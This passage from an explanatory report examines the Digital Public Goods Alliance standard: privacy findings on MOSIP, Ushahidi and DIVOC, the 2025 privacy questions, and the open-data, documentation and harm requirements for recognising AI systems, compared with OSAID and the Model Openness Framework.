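To compare answers with actual designs, the researchers studied three DPGs that each had more than a million users and some privacy documentation. They read the technical documents but did not test the code. They drew diagrams of how personal data moved through each system and used LINDDUN, an established method, to look for privacy threats.

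**MOSIP** is a platform on which governments build national ID systems. By the DPGA's 2026 count, five live systems built on it hold about 168 million registrations. Its answer was among the more careful ones, with a link to detailed security documentation, but the researchers still identified five concerns:

- During one kind of identity check, a bank or other organisation receives the person's temporary ID number and one-time password unencrypted. MOSIP offers another method, eSignet, that reduces this risk.
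- A system for anonymous statistics removes some fields but keeps gender, location and year of birth, which someone might combine with other data to identify people.
- The documentation suggested that operators' computers stored pre-registration data unencrypted.
- The terms "deactivation" and "decommission" left it unclear whether MOSIP ever permanently deletes data such as fingerprints.
- An operator can record consent on a resident's behalf, possibly without explaining the terms.

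MOSIP replied that most of the findings came from errors in its documentation, not its software. It confirmed this for the unencrypted pre-registration data and corrected the text. The researchers don't say which other findings MOSIP attributed to documentation. The reply weakens the case that MOSIP's software was unsafe. But it also means that the reviewers, who rely on documents, had approved a solution whose documents were wrong on a basic point of security.

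**Ushahidi** is a platform for collecting and mapping reports from the public during elections, disasters and protests. Its answer described encrypted connections and restricted server access. The researchers found that it kept copies of Twitter posts after users had deleted them. Its tools for hiding a reporter's identity were optional and, as far as the documentation showed, worked only for reports submitted through its own surveys, not for emails or text messages. The researchers also concluded that the database stored reports in plain text even when the public site hid the reporter's details. This could endanger activists if a dishonest administrator or the police obtained the database. Ushahidi hadn't replied by publication. The researchers noted that its use of Twitter posts had since dropped sharply.

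DIVOC is a platform for running health campaigns, which countries have used to issue and verify more than two billion COVID-19 vaccination certificates. The project declared that it collected no personal data, because the governments that run the platform collect the data. MOSIP and Ushahidi also leave collection to adopters, yet both projects declared that they collected personal data. The researchers reported no privacy concerns about DIVOC, which gave adopters template privacy policies and detailed guidance on access and backups.

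DIVOC's clean result partly reflects a limit of the method. DIVOC left many privacy features to adopters, so the researchers had less to criticise than with MOSIP, which had built and documented more. DIVOC's declaration also suggests that the count of 101 was too low, since other solutions may have handled personal data through their adopters and answered "no" for the same reason.

### Two remedies

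Gopi and colleagues advised the DPGA not to respond with more detailed questions. They argued that agreeing on a single global privacy standard would be politically difficult because attitudes to privacy vary between cultures. Good practice also depends on the technology, and the same detailed rules would be unlikely to suit both a national ID system and a machine learning model.

The researchers proposed that each applicant that handles personal data should complete a privacy impact assessment, a structured analysis of what personal data a product collects and how it uses, shares and maintains it. An applicant could hire a certified assessor or carry out the assessment itself. In either case the DPGA would publish the full answers without giving a verdict, leaving governments and other adopters to judge them. The researchers accepted that this would make it harder for new projects to qualify.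 A certified assessment might cost more, while a self-assessment would take more of a small team's time. Any assessment would also go out of date as developers added features.

The DPGA's Privacy Expert Group, which included seven outside specialists from law, technology and international organisations, identified impact assessments as relevant documents. But according to the DPGA's *Enhanced Privacy Framework for the DPG Standard*, the Standard Council settled on questions instead. It decided that these assessments went beyond a review of design and development, because organisations typically use them to evaluate how a privacy policy works in operation.

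That reasoning has some merit, because a developer who doesn't run the system can't fully assess how a particular ministry will use it. But the DPGA's own voluntary guidance recommends impact assessments as a way "to demonstrate privacy-by-design", which the review is meant to cover. A developer could assess the product and state which risks depend on the adopter.

### The six privacy considerations

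*DPGA Launches Strengthened Privacy and Data Security Framework for Digital Public Goods Standard* (Taneja, 2025) announced six mandatory considerations in September 2025. New applicants must address them immediately, and owners of existing DPGs do so at their annual renewal. Five questions cover the six considerations, because some questions address two.

| Consideration | What the applicant must answer | Related finding by Gopi and colleagues |
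|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Whether the solution collects only the personal data it needs to work | Answers seldom mentioned minimisation |
| User consent | How users learn that the solution collects their data | 17% covered notice and consent |
| Transparency of use | What documents explain consent, the reasons for collecting data and the handling of users' requests | Over half supplied no documents |
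| Privacy by design | How the solution can delete personal data | About 25% addressed privacy by design, at least in part |
| Data retention | The same question about deletion | Few solutions let users delete data on request |
| Access controls | Where the solution processes personal data and which components give access to it (also used for transparency) | 40% of answers were unspecific |

The question on processing and access is probably the most useful of the five. ClinicBook's developers would have to name the registration screen, the patient database and the reporting tool, and say who can open each, rather than make a general statement about best practice. The request for documents should also reduce the number of applications that have none, although Gopi and colleagues considered a privacy policy alone insufficient.

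The DPGA improved the deletion question before the launch. Applicants must now identify the solution's deletion mechanisms, whereas the version in the expert group's report only required them to say whether it had "any mechanisms". They can still answer the minimisation question with a simple "yes". ClinicBook's developers would give a more convincing answer by explaining why they need each field and dropping any they can't justify.

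The consent question covers only whether users know about the data collection, not whether they agree to it. MOSIP could answer it by describing a notice on the registration screen, without disclosing that an operator can tick the consent box for a resident. The separate request for documents on consent may reveal this, if the documents are accurate.

None of the five questions settles who is responsible for what, the problem in 17% of the answers. Nor do they address DIVOC's situation, in which an owner declares no personal data because only adopters collect it. The DPGA deals with responsibility in a voluntary annex, the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Privacy & Data Security Best Practices for Digital Public Goods*, which recommends that applicants state which duties they accept and which fall outside their control. The annex also recommends:

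- an impact assessment, especially for high-risk uses of data
- a map showing where personal data enters the system, where it goes and where it is stored
- a policy on how long to keep data and how to delete it securely
- encryption of stored data as well as data in transit
- access according to a person's role, with regular reviews
- a public contact for reporting security problems.

A small project can appoint an existing team member or an outside consultant as its data protection officer. Applicants should read both the annex and Taneja's announcement before applying, because the DPGA's submission guide doesn't spell out the five new questions.

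The new questions are more specific than the old one, but they avoid part of the difficulty that Gopi and colleagues foresaw. They require explanations and don't impose detailed technical rules, so the DPGA doesn't need worldwide agreement on, say, how many years a clinic may keep a record. But reviewers still have to decide whether an explanation is good enough, and Taneja gives no threshold. Under the researchers' proposal, an adopter would have had a full assessment to read. A ministry considering ClinicBook can still ask its developers for one, since the annex recommends it.

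The Digital Public Goods Alliance reported no evaluation of the new privacy questions in its posts from July to November 2026, so it is unclear whether the share of vague answers has fallen. Researchers could find out by repeating the 2023 analysis, because applicants' answers are public and every owner who renewed on time should have answered the new questions by September 2026.

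## Judging an AI system against the standard

An AI system has to meet the same nine indicators as any other solution, and the DPGA adds requirements for its data, documentation and possible harms. The data rule is the hardest to meet. The owner must release, under open licences, all the data used to train, validate and test the system. The DPGA's expert group had recommended a weaker rule, and the DPGA was reviewing the requirement in 2026.

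### From AI models to AI systems

The UN's 2020 definition of digital public goods covered "open AI models". A model consists of an architecture, which is the structure of its calculations, and parameters, which are the numbers that training produces, mainly weights. Someone with only the architecture and weights can run and adjust the model, but can't see its training data or retrain it from scratch.

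The DPGA therefore assesses the whole system, including data and code. In line with OECD guidelines, Mirón Torres describes an AI system as a machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations, decisions or content to meet objectives set by people. This description covers crop-forecasting systems as well as chatbots.

Training data already had to be open before 2025. In a GitHub discussion (2023), Mirón Torres wrote that a model's code needed a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI) and that its training datasets had to be publicly available. The 2025 rule also includes validation data, which developers use to compare versions, and test data, which they use to measure the finished system.

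### What the expert group recommended

In 2023 the DPGA and UNICEF brought together more than 50 experts, including staff of OSI, Creative Commons, Google and several UN agencies. The group sent its recommendations to the Standard Council in August 2024. Gimpel reports in *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* that members didn't fully agree on every point.

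The group considered grading AI systems by how many components their owners release, but chose a pass/fail test because the standard itself has no grades. A model would pass if it met the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which OSI was then finishing. The OSAID requires detailed information about the training data but not the release of all the data. The group also wanted developers to release as much data as possible. Those who couldn't release everything could provide a sample, synthetic data modelled on the original, or instructions for applying to see the real data.

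Suppose the developers of ClinicBook, the invented clinic records system, train a model to predict which tuberculosis patients will stop taking their medicine. They can't publish the patients' records, so the model fails under the rule the DPGA adopted. Under the group's recommendations, they could instead have described the records in detail, published artificial ones with similar patterns and let researchers apply to see the originals.

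### Why the DPGA went further

Nordhaug (2024), the DPGA's chief executive, gave the organization's reasons in *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods*, the day after OSI released the OSAID. She was concerned that a more permissive rule for AI could undermine the DPGA's new requirement that datasets be openly licensed in full. She also argued that SDG relevance, platform independence and "do no harm" set DPGs apart from other open-source products, and that an AI system needs open training data for those reasons.

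The argument is strongest for platform independence. If only the original developer holds the data, a ministry can't hire another contractor to rebuild the model when it goes out of date. Open data also helps outsiders look for bias, for example by checking whether a skin-disease model learned from images of dark skin. But for the tuberculosis model, publishing the data would itself harm patients. The link to SDG relevance is weaker, since a reviewer doesn't need to read any records to see that the model serves a health goal.

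Nordhaug accepted that fewer AI systems might qualify. She wrote that the standard might become more permissive. But she said the DPGA first needed to understand new approaches to consent, licensing and data governance, and to hear more from the "global majority", roughly the countries outside the rich West. The Council published its proposal on 5 November 2024 for four weeks of comment, and the new requirements took effect in 2025.

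The DPGA asked for less on harm than its experts had proposed. The group wanted every developer to supply an AI risk assessment, a guide to responsible use and a plan for building in safety. The DPGA encourages comprehensive risk assessments but doesn't require them. The group also proposed a mandatory estimate of the carbon emissions from training, which isn't among the requirements Mirón Torres lists. Gimpel had noted that such estimates depend on a country's energy sources and the age of the hardware, so they could make small developers in poorer countries look worse.

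### What the owner must release

| Component | What it includes | Licence terms |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All datasets used for training, validation and testing | A licence that conforms to the Open Definition |
| Development code | Code for preparing data and for training, validating and testing the model | A licence approved by OSI |
| Other code | Code for running the model, supporting libraries and tools | A licence approved by OSI |
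| Architecture | The type of model, its layers and its structure | A licence approved by OSI |
| Parameters | Weights, coefficients and settings such as hyperparameters, which control training | Terms that conform to the Open Source Definition |

The Open Source Definition is OSI's set of criteria for software licences. The wording for parameters is slightly looser than for code, because it appears to allow terms that OSI has not approved if they meet the same criteria.

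The standard still excludes responsible AI licences (RAIL), even though developers might expect them to help under Indicator 9. These licences let people reuse a model but ban certain harmful uses. The expert group advised against accepting them because they restrict users' freedom and are hard to enforce. Some members also feared that developers would treat the licences as a substitute for making their models safer.

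A small system can meet these terms without great difficulty. A team that builds a tool for identifying maize diseases could photograph the leaves itself, publish the photos under CC BY and release its code and weights. Meeting the terms may be harder if the team saves time by fine-tuning, which means further training a model that someone else has trained. Mirón Torres writes that "all data used in an AI system must be open and available", which on a plain reading includes the data used to train the original model. The team should settle this point with the DPGA before building on a model whose data it can't release.

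Releasing test data can also make the test less reliable. Later developers can train on the published photos, deliberately or by accident, and their models will then score higher on that test than they would on new photos. The maize team would need fresh photos to measure its next version fairly.

### Documentation and evidence of harm

The documentation must allow a technically skilled person who doesn't know the system to understand, use and adapt it. Developers may choose their own format but must cover at least the following:

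| Subject | Minimum content |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, date, developer and contact; intended uses and users, and uses that are out of scope; performance figures; known weaknesses and possible biases |
| Data | Name, version and creator; origin, definitions of fields, quality and limitations; number and format of records, and any labels or splits; sources, collection, cleaning and labelling |

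The applicant must also explain how the developers considered harm, under five headings that the DPGA bases on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The last column of the table below shows what the maize team could discuss.

| Heading | What the applicant must cover | Example for the maize tool |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Effects on people, especially vulnerable groups, and engagement with those affected | The loss to a farmer who destroys a healthy crop after a wrong diagnosis |
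| Bias and fairness | Fairness assessment and steps to monitor and reduce bias | Accuracy on local varieties and on photos from cheap phones |
| Risks and harms | Validation tests, misuse, unintended uses and guardrails | Farmers using the tool on cassava, which it has never seen |
| Mitigations | Checks on accuracy, robustness and security, and human oversight | Referring uncertain cases to an agricultural adviser |
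| Transparency | How the model reaches its results and what users learn about it | Showing which part of the leaf led to the diagnosis |

Mirón Torres sets no minimum score for accuracy or fairness, so a developer can satisfy these headings by reporting a weakness honestly. Reviewers again depend on the applicant's own account. In an earlier discussion paper, the expert group had preferred public verification to self-declaration, but Stinckwich and colleagues point out that the final recommendations included no independent check.

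### How the threshold compares with OSAID and MOF

The Model Openness Framework (MOF), a Linux Foundation scheme, sorts models into three classes by which of 16 components their developers release. The lowest is Class III (open model), followed by Class II (open tooling) and Class I (open science).

| Scheme | Result | Requirement for training data |
|---|---|---|
| DPG Standard | Pass or fail | Release all of it under open licences |
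| OSAID | Pass or fail | Give enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system |
| MOF Class I | Highest of three classes | Release it |

Mirón Torres calls the standard compatible with both OSAID and MOF Class I, but its compatibility with OSAID runs in only one direction. A developer who releases all the components the DPGA requires also gives users what OSI asks for, but a developer who meets OSAID by describing private data will fail the DPGA's review. Gimpel places OSAID at roughly MOF's open tooling class, depending on how much a developer releases. Neither OSAID nor MOF tests whether a system serves an SDG or does harm, so even a top MOF class isn't enough for recognition.

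### Two kinds of language model

Most well-known downloadable language models are "open-weight", meaning their developers release the weights but not the training data. A presentation from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, CSCS (2026), puts Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek in this group. It lists Olmo, Apertus and K2 as "fully open" because their developers share the data and code as well.

| Component | Open weights, unreleased data | Released data that includes web text |
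|---|---|---|
| Data | Fails | Uncertain, because many pages carry no open licence |
| Development code | Fails if the developer keeps it private | Passes with a licence approved by OSI |
| Architecture | Passes with a licence approved by OSI | Passes with a licence approved by OSI |
| Parameters | Pass unless the terms restrict use | Pass unless the terms restrict use |
| Likely result | Ineligible | Depends on how the reviewers treat the rights in the web pages |

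Open-weight models do not meet the standard, however permissive the licence on the weights. The Digital Public Goods Alliance considers it a misuse of the term to call such systems "open-source AI".

Apertus, a Swiss model, shows why the second case is harder. IDM's *Swiss Open Source AI Targets Compliance* reports that its developers used only publicly available data, removed personal information and respected websites' requests to opt out. These are sensible precautions, but publicly available data is not necessarily openly licensed. A newspaper may let anyone read its website without letting them republish its articles, and a site that doesn't opt out hasn't granted an open licence.

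Some developers put an open licence on the whole collection. One such licence, the Open Data Commons licence ODC-By, is on the DPGA's approved list, but it covers rights in the database and not necessarily in each text inside it. A reviewer who checked only the collection's licence might approve it. The DPGA's ownership question for datasets suggests a stricter reading, in which the applicant would have to show a right to license the contents. It is unclear from Mirón Torres's announcement which reading applies. To avoid the risk of rejection on this point, a developer would have to train only on text that is itself openly licensed or in the public domain, which leaves much less text to use.

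### The case for degrees of openness

The Asian Development Bank, a DPGA member, commissioned United Nations University to study what an AI system should have to do to qualify as a digital public good. The resulting report launched on 25 June 2026, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods Report* (2026), a press release from UN ODET, the UN's digital technology office. For the study, Stinckwich and colleagues reviewed policy, legal and technical documents, interviewed experts from governments, the UN, companies, universities and civil society, and surveyed 37 people.

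The survey is weak evidence on its own. The researchers divided its 37 answers to compare regions with different levels of readiness for AI, which left few people in each group. Their finding that respondents in less prepared countries cared more about free access, local languages and training is plausible but tentative. The argument about openness depends more on their reasoning than on the survey.

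They argue that openness is a matter of degree, because a developer can release some components and withhold others, or release them in stages. They would use MOF to describe how open a system is, without requiring any particular class. For sensitive data they propose governed access, in which an institution decides who may use the data and on what conditions. Tarkowski (2025), in a white paper for OSI and the think tank Open Future, had also called for a shift from open data towards "data commons". Stinckwich and colleagues warn that making the label unattainable would block useful work, and that diluting it would undermine trust.

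The DPGA replied two days before the launch. In *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) wrote that the standard sets a threshold at MOF's most demanding class, and that an AI system "either is or isn't a DPG". They conceded that some useful systems trained on sensitive data can't currently qualify, but they would rather develop better tools for governing data before considering a lower threshold. In the meantime, the DPGA favours small, local models built for particular tasks, which are cheaper to run and easier to audit.

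The DPGA could keep openness as a pass/fail threshold and still set it low enough to accept governed access for patient records, much as its expert group recommended in 2024. The stronger objection is practical, because reviewers would have to judge whether a hospital's access procedure was fair, and a hospital could promise access and then refuse nearly everyone. Governed access also usually involves asking applicants what they want the data for, while the DPGA doesn't let owners of open datasets turn people away because of their intended use. An exception for AI would need its own rules on who decides, how quickly and with what right of appeal.

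Until then, the developers of the tuberculosis model could apply for recognition of their software alone. A team with some openly licensed data could also submit that data as a dataset, a practice the expert group wanted the DPGA to encourage.

### The 2026 review

Gimpel and Mirón Torres confirmed in June 2026 that the Digital Public Goods Alliance was reviewing how the open-data rule applies to AI. The Alliance announced no result in its posts up to 18 November 2026, so applicants should assume the 2025 rule still applies.

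Discussion continued that month at the DPGA's annual meeting in Paris. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Attribution, Commons and Open Source AI* (2026) announced a session with OSI, Creative Commons and the DPGA's standards team on putting OSAID into practice. The agenda included licensing, privacy, verification and whether it helps to distinguish open-weight models from open-source AI. Another session was about how the standard could encourage AI systems to credit their sources. The foundation cited research in which over 30% of answers from leading consumer AI tools gave no source. Kazakhstan, which joined the DPGA at the meeting, plans to work with the Asian Development Bank and United Nations University to test frameworks for sharing AI-based DPGs, using its own government projects.

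### The recognised systems and the DPGs for AI collection

Stinckwich and colleagues' study is inconsistent about how many AI systems the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) has recognised. In the foreword, the rector says there are none, but the main text refers to "very few" tentative approvals. It also describes a small number of submissions under review in late 2025, with questions about training data still open. The DPGA listed three AI systems on its registry in 2026.

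The Biomass Prediction Model, one of the recognised systems, uses satellite images, which present fewer obstacles than patient records or web text. The US government's Landsat images, for instance, are in the public domain and show forests rather than identifiable people. Developers preparing an application can use the registry to read the answers that owners gave for recognised systems, including the data licences they cited.

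The DPGs for AI collection, which the DPGA launched on 29 October 2026, is a separate list of DPGs that help people build or check AI. Its first entries include language datasets, safety tools and a platform for comparing models. A dataset or program in the collection has therefore passed the requirements for its own category, not the data rule for AI systems. The DPGA runs the collection with the UN's computing centre, the research group Digital Futures Lab and the Open Data Institute (ODI). ODI is helping to write the selection criteria and developing a toolkit for assessing readiness for AI.

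According to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPGs for AI Collection*, the selection favours tools with a documented impact that suit places with few resources or languages with little data. The owner of an existing DPG can ask by email to join, but anyone else must first apply for recognition under the standard.
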